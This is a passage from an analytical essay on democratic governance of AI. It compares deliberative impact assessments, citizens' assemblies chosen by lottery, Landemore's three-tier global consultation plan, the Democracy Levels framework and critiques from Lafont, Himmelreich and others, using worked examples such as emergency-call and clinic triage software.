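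The affected people who take part largely select themselves. In the August version, Fourie preferred officials to invite everybody they thought the system would affect, with organisations representing those people as a second choice. Few of two million patients would come, and those who did would tend to have free time or a grievance. This matters less for discovering effects, since a single patient can reveal that the software doesn't understand her language, but it matters a great deal when the group has to judge whether shorter waits are worth the loss of 600 jobs. Selection by lottery, the other main design for deliberation, is meant to reduce this self-selection.

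The framework also gives no rule for weighing a gain in health against a loss of work, though the August version had one. Participants scored each effect for significance (from −2 to 2), for scale (from 1 for fewer than 10,000 people to 5 for more than 10 million) and for likelihood (from 1 to 5). They multiplied each effect's three scores and added up the results. In the clinic example, a strong and likely health gain for two million people would score 2 × 4 × 3 = 24. The near-certain loss of the clerks' jobs would score −2 × 1 × 5 = −10, so the software's total score would be 14.

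These totals are sensitive to individual judgements. If the participants thought the health gain unlikely, it would score only 8 and the total would be −2. The formula also contains a hidden judgement about how much the number of people affected should matter, since patients count for only four times as much as clerks although there are over 3,000 times as many patients. Fourie warned that the scores were not objective and were mainly for comparing different people's assessments. His verbal scale avoids the false precision but leaves participants to weigh the effects themselves.

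Risk-based regulation has the same difficulty. Ebers lists reconciling conflicting values and setting acceptable levels of risk among its known problems. Officials making public decisions about AI could also borrow a method for weighing harm and benefit, such as the framework in *AI in Public Decision‐Making* (de Fine Licht and Folland, 2025). But any method will favour some people over others. Deliberation can add a written statement that the department put shorter waits ahead of 600 jobs, which the clerks can then dispute.

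### Where AI companies belong in the discussion

Buhmann and Fieseler's *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* (2023) gives a more detailed answer to the problem of including developers in deliberation. It argues that public deliberation about AI needs the industry because so much of the technology is opaque, and it distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Strategic opacity occurs when a company deliberately keeps its system secret, whether to protect users' privacy or to avoid accountability. Expert opacity means that specialists can understand the system but ordinary people can't. True opacity means that even the developers can't fully understand the system, because it changes in use and contains reused code that nobody fully understands.

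The strongest argument for deliberation concerns AI systems that are opaque even to their developers. If the developer can't foresee how a system will affect people, some of the missing knowledge lies with those who use it or live with its decisions. A law requiring the company to explain its system won't produce that knowledge, so someone has to ask these people.

Buhmann and Fieseler do not put everyone in one room. They spread the work over three linked venues and give companies a different role in each:

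| Venue | Main task | Role of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Expert committees | Evaluate systems and propose technical tools and policies | Active |
| The public sphere | Judge effects in daily life, raise new problems and resist bad systems or policies | Passive |
| "AI mini-publics" | Explain expert findings to the public, and carry public concerns back | None, wherever possible |

The arrangement depends on outsiders trusting experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. The proposed safeguard comes from the political theorist Alfred Moore. The experts vote, and a decision requires both a majority and confirmation from the dissenters that the others properly considered their criticisms and that they had ample opportunity to change the result. A patient who knows nothing about machine learning can still learn something from whether the dissenters were satisfied with the process.

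For the clinic software, this would mean that the company helped experts test the error rates but had no part in judging whether the clerks should go. That seems a clear improvement on Fourie's arrangement, but keeping the third venue independent would be difficult. Buhmann and Fieseler count think tanks and interest groups as "mini-publics", along with citizens' assemblies. They suggest that groups convened by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers or the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, could fill this role. But they also say that these venues must exclude anyone with an organised interest, which would rule out interest groups.

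They take seriously the worry that companies would use deliberation for "ethics washing", holding friendly meetings to put off regulation. A company may well find it easier to discuss a disputed practice than to stop it. They reply that responsible conduct often begins as ceremony and becomes real later, and that companies unable to explain their own systems will need public trust badly enough to engage honestly. They add that an industry that stays out of politics altogether may be a bigger threat to responsible innovation.

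The reply is plausible for expert and true opacity, where a company benefits from other people's help. It is weak for strategic opacity. A company that hides its error rates because they are bad has no reason to volunteer them, and the company in the clinic example disclosed them only because the group could insist. A group generally needs a law to have that power. The AI Act's documentation and logging duties would provide information for such a discussion, so this kind of deliberation depends on regulation as well as supplementing it.

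### Governing AI as an investment in public goods

Fourie and the two Norwegian-based scholars focus mainly on how to discuss a given system. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), a group led by the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen addresses the more basic question of what governments should want from AI. They criticise existing policy as reactive and punitive, and propose an approach they call power-sharing liberalism.

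They argue that technology ought to advance human flourishing, and that people can't flourish without autonomy, which includes both protection from interference and a share in governing their community. Autonomy in this sense requires democracy, because people live under shared rules and should have a chance to shape them. It also requires an economy in which people have productive work and some power over it, so a government that let AI replace most workers and sent them cheques would not have done enough.

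This proposal differs from Fourie's in its second step. Fourie brings in affected people so that officials can better judge a system's benefits. Allen and colleagues count taking part in government as one of the benefits, so a policy that made everybody richer but gave them no say would fail by Allen and colleagues' standard.

They find three gaps in the version of the EU's AI Act available around the end of 2023. It neglected harm from developing AI, such as poor working conditions and damage to the climate. It failed to ban some dangerous uses, including facial recognition linked to human rights abuses. It also had no strategy for spotting new dangers as systems grew more powerful. The final Act does more to address this third gap by placing duties on developers of models with systemic risk.

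Allen and colleagues would keep a good deal of risk-based regulation. Of their six tasks for government, the first three are preventing harm, watching for dangerous new capabilities and blocking malicious users. For the first of these they adopt the EU's four risk levels. The other three tasks are investments:

- research on uses of AI that benefit the public but that companies have little commercial reason to develop, such as tools that help people recognise fraud and misinformation
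- more engineers and ethicists in public service, helped by an expectation that technical graduates will spend part of their careers there
- stronger democratic institutions, through civic education, voting reform and digital tools for public discussion

They also want publicly owned computing power, so officials can test AI models without relying on the companies that make them. In the clinic example, a government that followed this advice might fund triage software in all five languages itself, instead of waiting to see what a company offered.

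This programme is wider than deliberation, and much of it would be useful however a government made its decisions about AI. It is also less precise, because the authors neither cost nor rank the investments, and "human flourishing" is broad enough to cover almost any project. Several of their recommendations built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

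Most of the power that the plan takes from companies would go to public agencies rather than to the public itself. The authors recognize this problem and say the transfer succeeds only if a self-governing public can steer those agencies. But their main remedies, such as ranked-choice voting, would affect AI policy slowly and indirectly. They mention more direct methods only briefly. Governments could use tax credits or research money to encourage developers to let the public help design their systems, and AI companies could add members of the public to their boards or routinely consult citizens' assemblies.

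## The case for citizens' assemblies on AI

Allen and colleagues mention citizens' assemblies only briefly, but some writers want assemblies to help settle what AI is for and how fast companies should develop it. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early version of this case in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation and the staff of DemocracyNext have made similar arguments.

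Most of these advocates would add assemblies to risk-based regulation rather than replace it. An assembly could choose the error limit for an emergency-call tool, for example, and a regulator could then enforce it.

### Why choose members by lottery

Members of a citizens' assembly are drawn by lot, so they don't owe their seats to an AI company or a political party. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that a handful of executives and officials make the big decisions about AI in private, and that money and politics push all of them to go faster. A retired bus driver on an assembly may own technology shares or support the governing party, but nobody chose her for that reason or can remove her for how she votes.

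Random selection stops a company from picking an assembly's members, but the company can still try to influence the officials who write the question, the experts who brief the group or the foundation that pays for it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay on the oversight of advanced AI, therefore overstates the case when it claims that random selection "shields against capture", meaning control by the interests that a body is supposed to oversee. A lottery still improves on Fourie's arrangement, in which developers are present when officials decide, because an assembly can question a company as a witness and then deliberate without it.

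Advocates also argue that a mixed group notices things that experts miss. AI experts tend to have similar educations, incomes and jobs, so adding a tenth expert to a committee of nine may not add a new experience of the technology. A lottery is more likely to bring in people with different experiences. If 5% of a county's residents speak a language that an emergency-call tool handles badly, a random group of 29 residents has a 77% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 100 has a 99% chance. Very small minorities can still be absent, since a minority that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having nobody in a group of 100.

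This is a good argument for letting assemblies look for problems, but a weaker one for letting them estimate how often a system fails. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) accept that non-experts should not make technical decisions, just as nobody wants an untrained person to diagnose an illness. But they argue that many decisions about AI, such as what goals to give a system, depend heavily on values, and that past assemblies have handled similarly complex subjects with help from experts.

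The broadest argument is that everyone should have a say in choices that will change everyone's life. Austin quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Even if that trade is worthwhile, Altman would be making it for people who never agreed to it. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when the decision harms or benefits outsiders, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of consulting them. A company's choice of a safety threshold for releasing a powerful model could meet all three conditions, unlike its choice of office software.

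Polls already sample public opinion on AI, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only broad indications of what people think of different proposals. In one poll Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. A respondent who favours a pause hasn't had to decide how long it should last or what would end it.

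An assembly can work through those details, but very few people get to sit on one. A British adult's chance of sitting on a national assembly of 100 people is roughly one in half a million. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* page answers that people cannot all take part in every decision all the time, and that lotteries at least rotate the responsibility. Some democratic theorists object to assemblies because a lottery gives everyone only an equal chance of a say, not an actual say.

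### What "democratising AI" means

AI companies often use democratic language for something quite different. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four meanings in circulation:

- letting more people use AI
- helping more people build it
- sharing the profits more widely
- giving more people influence over decisions about it

These aims can conflict. Suppose a company has an AI tool for discovering drugs. Only a fairly small number of researchers would benefit much from it, and someone else could use it to design a chemical weapon. If the public decided to restrict the tool to licensed laboratories, fewer people could use it, but more people would have influenced how society uses it. Seger and colleagues put shared influence over such decisions ahead of wider access, because wider access is worth having only if the people it affects want it. A company that merely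 makes its model free to download has therefore not democratised AI in the sense that matters most to them.

They see representative deliberation, their term for what assemblies do, as a way around two weaknesses of the alternatives. National institutions have no authority over effects abroad, and open consultations attract self-selected participants. They say the goal is legitimacy, which they define as acceptance that the process was fair and well considered. This is perceived legitimacy, but their objection to self-selected participants is mostly about normative legitimacy, since the public might well accept the result of an open consultation without knowing who had replied to it.

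### Landemore's three-tier plan

In early 2024, Landemore and others promoted a plan to launch a permanent global assembly at a United Nations summit that September. A later plan responds to "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published the following month, Landemore objects that the signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI, and mention society only as a beneficiary.

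Her first choice would be several years of face-to-face deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. Because AI may not leave that much time, she proposes three tiers that move at different speeds:

1. **A global consultation run by AI.** Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a short draft "constitution" within months. The draft can record regional disagreements, such as a Western emphasis on personal privacy and a greater interest in Africa and India in controlling their own data and developing their economies.

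2. **A live online deliberation.** Participants from around the world talk to one another, with AI systems as facilitators. They test the draft, change what does not hold up and correct the reasons that the AI models gave for it.

3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Countries and regions hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. The results go to a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, which can approve, amend or replace the earlier texts.

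The world will at least have the first draft if powerful AI arrives sooner than expected. With more time, the slower tiers can correct that draft before people treat it as settled.

Landemore asks the AI companies to run the first tier because nobody else can reach so many people at once. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta reports about as many for its assistant. She cites companies' earlier experiments with public input as evidence that the method can work at scale. In one of them, Anthropic used AI to interview nearly 81,000 users in a single week.

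Landemore concedes that this first tier has several weaknesses. Chatbot users do not represent humanity, so the draft would have limited legitimacy. The models that write it are not neutral either. The Economist compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey and found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in the survey's 88 countries, and that some were more secular or individualist than any society. Outsiders would also struggle to see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. Landemore suggests that several models could debate the draft and record their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models.

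She responds to the problem of representation by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of throwing them out. The comparison shows that a flawed beginning can lead to something better, but not that this one would. Women gained the vote through long campaigns against people who benefited from excluding them, and there is no guarantee that anyone will campaign as hard to correct a document written by chatbots.

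The plan would also reduce the independence that makes assemblies attractive. People drawn by lot owe nothing to AI companies, but in the first tier the companies would ask the questions, host the conversations and provide the models that summarise them. Participants would not talk to one another, so the tier would be a very large consultation rather than deliberation. Landemore wants the UN to keep the companies from owning the process. That safeguard depends on the third tier, which is the most likely to lose its funding or run out of time.

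The finished constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and those who ignored it would lose some standing. Landemore admits that many governments violate the Declaration daily. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of computer chips. But the governments that control the research and the chips would have to agree to impose these penalties, and the United States, which has a strong position in both, might itself refuse to take part.

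### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a global assembly with a more specific task. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He promised independent evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic's systems, similar to an employee's. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise for OpenAI.

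Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that these promises will not end the race, because there are two races. AI companies compete with one another, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage. The main American argument against binding rules is that China would win, so if the governments stopped racing, the companies would lose their best excuse.

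Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave first. The stag represents AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare represents whatever a country can gain by racing.

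Some illustrative numbers show how much trust this takes. The table gives one country's payoff, which depends on what its rival does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 3 |

If the country believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. Holding back is therefore better only if 4*p* exceeds 3, or *p* exceeds 75%. A government that is 70% sure its rival will hold back should race, even though both countries would be better off if neither did.

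More players make this harder. If an AI company has four competitors that decide independently, and any one of them could ruin the arrangement, the company needs to be about 93% sure that each will cooperate to be 75% sure that all four will.

The numbers depend on Landemore and Tang's belief that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Suppose a government disagrees and thinks that racing while its rival holds back would be worth 5. It would then do better by racing whatever its rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and even complete trust in its rival would not change its mind. President Trump seems closer to this view. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

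Landemore and Tang say that governments that do prefer mutual cooperation, the stag in a stag hunt, need assurance rather than force. Each side needs a way to verify what the other is doing and a witness that everyone finds credible. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some verification, but the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

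An assembly alone probably could not convince one country that another is holding back on AI. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is holding back. For a reassuring report to raise that to 75%, the report must be three times as likely when Beijing is holding back as when it is racing. An assembly that clears an honest country 90% of the time would therefore have to catch at least 70% of cheating. If Washington started at 20%, the assembly would have to catch at least 92.5% to reach the same 75%. People drawn by lot can't inspect data centres, so their report could only be as accurate as the inspectors' evidence.

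Somebody has to decide how fast AI development may go, and an assembly could still help with that in a way inspectors can't. A limit chosen by people from every region would look less like an American or Chinese trick than one written in Washington, Beijing or San Francisco. This would help if both governments wanted to slow down but could not agree on terms. But each would have to trust how the other country's members were chosen. Beijing could stop organisers from inviting people freely, and Washington might assume that Chinese members were following instructions even if they weren't.

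Better inspection might matter more. If a country could detect cheating early enough to catch up, its payoff from holding back alone might rise from 0 to 2, and the trust it needed would fall from 75% to 50%. Governments could arrange such inspections without an assembly, though they might need some public pressure to do so.

An assembly might add to that pressure at home, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration still rejected a slowdown. An assembly's advice would be more specific than poll results, but it would represent the considered views of far fewer people, and a president who had ignored the polls could ignore it too.

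### How much power an assembly gets

A government can call almost any public meeting "democratic". Ovadya and colleagues developed the Democracy Levels framework partly to expose exaggerated claims of this kind. Its six levels describe how much power a government or company has handed over. The framework borrows the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving a person has handed over to the car. The examples below concern rules on using AI to persuade people:

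| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The authority writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the authority | Members make recommendations, and the authority decides how to interpret them |
| 2 | Specifies a decision | Members write rules that take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them under a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Members' rules take effect unless an agreed procedure finds them unworkable |
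| 4 | Starts automatically and binds | A new process begins whenever, say, a company is about to release a new model |
| 5 | Governs the whole area | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes, and check one another |

Most of the assemblies described so far belong at level 1. Snohomish County's does, because the county can reject its advice. Landemore's global constitution would too, because no government would have to follow it. Even the referendums in her third tier would bind only the countries that chose to be bound.

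Ovadya and colleagues also describe a hypothetical assembly for the UK government. It has 100 members, chosen by lot to match the population on age, gender, geography, education and home ownership. They meet for six full days and four evenings, a total of 60 hours, to recommend how the UK should address the risks of AI persuasion. Experts, interested groups and the government give evidence, and officials comment on the draft recommendations. The government promises to reply in public, present the recommendations to Parliament and carry out, as far as possible, those it accepts in principle. An independent body reports on the government's progress.

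Although this assembly is well funded and carefully designed, it is still at level 1 by the framework's definitions, because the government decides which recommendations to accept and what they mean in practice. For the assembly to reach level 2, its members would have to write rules precise enough for officials to apply directly, and the government would have to say in advance on what grounds it could veto them. That would give the members significantly more power, but it would also require much more of 100 amateurs with 60 hours.

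A higher level is not always better. The framework's second part assesses whether a process is good enough for the power it has. Organisers ask whether the members are representative and well informed, whether anybody could manipulate the process, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. The imaginary UK assembly does well on most of these questions, but few people outside it know it exists, and the organisers and government set its agenda. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a poor process binding power may lock in a bad decision. If the process is only advisory, somebody can still correct its mistakes.

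Levels can also mislead because they measure how much power an authority hands over within a given area, and the authority usually chooses the area. A binding vote on the colour of a warning label would be level 3, while advice that persuaded Parliament to ban a whole class of systems would be level 1. Ovadya and colleagues partly address this by asking organisers to state the process's scope, so anyone who quotes a level should also quote the scope.

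The framework can also help a government decide how much power to offer an assembly. Disagreement among powerful groups, distrust of the authority and large effects on outsiders are reasons to offer more, while emergencies are a reason to offer less. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could still be useful in emergencies by setting limits in advance on what officials may do and judging afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Officials would remain free to act quickly within those limits.

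### Global and local designs

Advocates disagree about where assemblies should sit. Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, set out several options for a global process in 2024. Three of them, from Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), differ mainly in who does the deliberating:

- **Distributed dialogue.** Partner organisations hold local discussions within a common framework, and a global report combines the results.
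- **Collective intelligence.** Participants join through digital platforms, some by invitation and others by choice, and their input goes to companies and policymakers.
- **A commissioning body.** A funded group of experts pays existing assemblies to consider AI. A permanent assembly on climate change might, for example, examine AI's environmental impact.

The last option is probably the cheapest way to get serious deliberation, because the assemblies already exist. But it would leave out countries that have none, and the experts would choose the questions. Distributed dialogue could reach many more places, but whoever combined a hundred local reports into one would greatly influence what the world appeared to think.

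Connected by Data now helps to run the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of international talks. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar track on climate, launched at the COP30 summit, as a model. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks the organisers of international talks to create "docking points", places on the agenda where they must hear and consider the conclusions of assemblies around the world. Funders would pay for community assemblies and for the staff who connect them to the talks. The campaign can draw on a new collection of more than 80 cases of public participation in AI, mentioned in Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026).

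The campaign has so far found few official processes to connect to. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the Citizens' Track held sessions as part of a separate "Multistakeholder Day". The same organisation's *Report on Designing AI Governance* dates a related session to 8 July, the day after the governments finished meeting.

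A better place on the programme might not have helped the campaign much. The Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticises "a glaring lack of clarity" about the UN dialogue's purpose. The dialogue's summaries will feed into talks between governments before the UN reviews its digital policy at the end of 2027, so an assembly's conclusions would go through at least two more rounds of discussion before any government had to act on them. The campaign will have another chance at the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its organisers are meanwhile developing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

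Others want a global body with real power. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly as part of a plan to give the public control over AI's rules and goals, a share of its profits, and governing stakes in powerful AI companies. The plan would go well beyond risk-based regulation or an advisory assembly. It would also need the agreement of governments and shareholders, who have the most reason to refuse because they would lose power.

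In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (DemocracyNext, 2025), Verhulst and Chwalisz think that money for a global assembly would do more good if spent on local and regional engagement. Their main objection is that no global authority has the power to enforce an assembly's recommendations. They also fear that a global group will agree only on generalities. They cite a global citizens' assembly on climate whose declaration had seven one-sentence statements, one of which was that all governments should affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. They find it hard to identify anything that changed as a result, apart from the participants' own experience.

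Verhulst and Chwalisz argue that local assemblies know how a system works in a particular place, and that residents are more likely to trust a process they can see. Snohomish County's assembly supports this, since its members could ask about two named tools and proposed specific error limits to a county that can switch the tools off. Verhulst and Chwalisz also refer to a database of 153 local AI initiatives, but these cover local governance in general, so the number is weak evidence about assemblies.

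Their argument works for choices about using AI, but not about creating it. Snohomish County can refuse to let software answer its emergency line, but it can't stop a company elsewhere from training a dangerous model, and its residents would face the consequences along with everyone else. If only local assemblies existed, the public would have less influence over the most powerful systems than over other AI.

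Verhulst and Chwalisz recommend national or EU-wide assemblies as well as local ones, to advise on European AI policy where an authority can act. This is practical because around 2,000 randomly selected people had already taken part in European panels by the time *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* appeared. The European Commission could, for example, ask such a panel whether to add a new use in schools to the AI Act's high-risk list. The Act sets criteria for that decision but does not weight them, so the panel could debate how much a pupil's dependence on the result should count against the system's possible benefits. If the Commission then added the use to the list, companies would have legal duties to meet.

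## The case for leaving AI policy to elected representatives and open public debate

Some people who want the public to control AI would leave decisions to elected representatives or to voters in a referendum, rather than to citizens' assemblies. Parties, unions, campaigners and journalists would openly debate the issues first. Several of these people still see a supporting role for assemblies. Their position is compatible with risk-based regulation, since an elected parliament can choose to regulate by risk, as the EU's did.

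### Why following an assembly may mean blind deference

If Snohomish County had let its 29 assembly members set a binding error limit for emergency-call tools, and they had chosen 15%, every other resident would have been subject to that limit when calling 911. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that such an arrangement is undemocratic, even if the limit is sensible.

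Her argument starts from the fact that laws coerce people. Lawmakers impose rules on people who have an equal right to make those rules, so they owe them reasons that address their actual views, however wrongheaded the views seem. Scientists, by contrast, can ignore a discredited theory to reach the truth faster.

Lafont accepts delegation when citizens have some reason to expect their delegate to decide as they would have done with the relevant information. She calls deference without any such reason "blind", and gives the example of a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. A voter who knows nothing about machine learning can still defer sensibly to a party that shares her values.

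The resident has no comparable reason to trust the assembly. She didn't choose the members, and they promised her nothing. Some of them probably share her values and others don't, but Lafont sees no more reason to assume that the majority shares them than that the minority does. The members have also heard days of evidence that the resident hasn't. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens' Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, therefore expect the members' views to diverge from the public's. If that happens, the public can't punish the members at the next election, as it may punish a politician who ignores voters.

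Lafont adds that people can't adopt a conclusion as their own without knowing the reasons for it. The members might have accepted 15% because human dispatchers make as many mistakes, or because faster answers save more lives than are lost to errors. If dispatchers improved, the first reason would support tightening the limit, but the second might not. A resident who knows only the number can obey the limit but can't tell what else accepting it commits her to.

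All this concerns normative rather than perceived legitimacy.

### Replies to Lafont

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a majority gives outsiders no reason to think they would have agreed with it. Recommendations in Snohomish County needed 80% support, or 24 votes if all 29 members voted. If the members were a true random sample, a vote of 24 to 5 would suggest that roughly 65% to 92% of residents would have reached the same view after the same process. A resident with no other evidence of what she would have thought should expect that she would have agreed with the majority.

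Lafont comes close to conceding this. The political theorist Robert Goodin asked her about a citizen who accepts majority rule because of a proof that, under certain conditions, she gets her way most often under that rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly. Someone who trusts an assembly because it resembles the population reasons in much the same way.

The reply has limits, though. People who volunteer for assemblies may differ from those who don't, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from a vote of 15 to 14. A deaf resident also has good reason to expect her view of a voice-based tool to differ from the average. So Lafont's objection is strongest when the vote is close or the decision falls hardest on a minority, and giving an assembly the last word in either case would be unwise.

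Defenders can also point out that most assemblies only advise, so residents still answer to a government they elected. Lafont doesn't object to that, but she and Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, think supporters of assemblies face a dilemma. If elected politicians prevail whenever the two disagree, they can ignore the assembly, but if the assembly prevails, a few people chosen by chance overrule everyone else's representatives. They also think the public ignores advisory panels because it has no role in them.

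Intermediate arrangements, such as level 2 of the Democracy Levels framework, make the dilemma less severe. A county council that could veto an assembly's rules would keep the final say, but would have to use its veto in public.

An assembly could study the error limit and publish its reasons before every resident votes in a referendum. Lafont welcomes this if voters use the assembly's work to make up their own minds, but objects if they copy its verdict. In her example, uninformed voters who follow an assembly raise support for a measure from 65% to 80%, and the measure's opponents then face what looks like overwhelming public approval. Voters also copy parties and newspapers, but Lafont can answer that they usually choose ones whose values they share.

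Lafont and Urbinati propose their own design, in which civil society groups would collect a modest number of signatures for a proposal and an assembly would review it, improve it and rank it against others. The authorities would then have to discuss it, or voters would decide in a referendum. A dispatchers' union could use this route to propose an error limit the county had never considered. Politicians may not like the idea. The Flemish Parliament voted down a bill on citizens' assemblies even though, in Lafont's view, conditions for it were close to ideal.

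The hardest objection for Lafont is that voters already defer to institutions they barely control. She has a good answer for parliaments, since candidates belong to parties, publish programmes and want to be re-elected. She has a harder time with agencies such as the EU's AI Office, whose staff are unelected and unknown to most Europeans. Voters can influence the office only through the politicians who set its powers and the courts that review its decisions.

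An assembly could have the same kind of indirect authority if an elected council created it and could abolish it. Lafont rejects a similar suggestion from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. She replies that people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they can later change their minds. The comparison is fair for an assembly with unlimited powers, but much less persuasive for one that sets a single error limit under a law passed by elected representatives, with a right of appeal to a court. Such an assembly would be at least as democratic as an agency that set the same limit.

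### What organised groups can do that an assembly can't

Drawing partly on their observation of two EU panels on technology, Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that assemblies tend to replace mass politics with a small group of "everyday citizens", pushing aside parties, trade unions and civil society. Organisers encourage participants to reach consensus, which leaves little room for anyone who thinks the whole policy is wrong. Petit and Oleart also note that consultancies that run assemblies have lobbied for more of them.

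Organised groups know more than people drawn by lot, and they last longer. A dispatchers' union hears about a tool's failures from members who use it every night, whereas an assembly member may first hear of the tool in the briefing. An assembly also breaks up after its last vote, but the company that sells the tool will still be there when the contract comes up for renewal. A union or a privacy group can be there too, with lawyers, and can raise the matter again if it loses. The residents who asked Snohomish County for a standing oversight board had presumably noticed that a temporary assembly can't do this.

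Groups can also choose their own subject, whereas an assembly must keep to its remit. An essay from Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, argues that when debate concentrates on safety or competitiveness, journalists and activists can widen it by asking who funds the research, who owns the data and who decides what counts as progress.

But organised groups don't represent everyone either. A dispatchers' union represents dispatchers, who may care more about their jobs than about how long callers wait, and people with no organisation have nobody to speak for them. The industry is also organised, and usually richer. These are the reasons for choosing assembly members by lottery. Assemblies and unions can still work together if organisers plan for it, since an assembly can call a union as a witness and a union can campaign for what the assembly recommends. Petit and Oleart want something close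 to this, with assemblies embedded in wider politics and in contact with organised groups. An assembly does harm when a government uses it as a reason to stop listening to everyone else.

### Himmelreich's argument that AI needs no new democracy

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the general demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this demand does not answer a real need for legitimacy and that it duplicates existing institutions. In his view, participation uses so many resources that it causes injustices of its own, and it is "morally myopic", creating popular oversights and new moral problems. He also argues that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

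*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out the first objection in more detail before disputing it. The objection is that participation takes money and time and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It would be justified if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into new systems of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these. When a court uses software to help with sentencing, for example, the coercion comes from the court, as it did before. He attributes the pervasive effects to the structure of society rather than to the software.

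Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because nobody can opt out of it once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They add that technology can't be neatly separated from society, since somebody has to define what "fair" means in a system, and that definition affects the people the system judges. The second point is stronger, since the first also applies to the electricity grid, which few people want to govern by assembly. Even if both points are right, they show only that decisions about AI need democratic authority. Himmelreich can agree and say that parliaments and councils already supply it.

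Much therefore depends on whether existing institutions give the public control. They mostly can when the government itself uses AI. Snohomish County can stop using Cora at any time, and residents can vote for candidates who promise to do so. But the assembly's members were surprised to learn that the county used the tool at all, and voters can't hold anybody responsible for a decision they have never heard of. Himmelreich's proposal to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic would suit this case well. Requiring the council to debate and vote on such tools before buying them would cost much less than an assembly.

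His claim is weaker for decisions inside AI companies, such as how much testing a powerful model needs before release. Congress could regulate these decisions but has passed no general law on AI, so the public has little control over them yet. People in other countries, who would share the danger, have no vote in American elections. An advisory assembly would not solve either problem without a law behind it, but it could at least include people from other countries.

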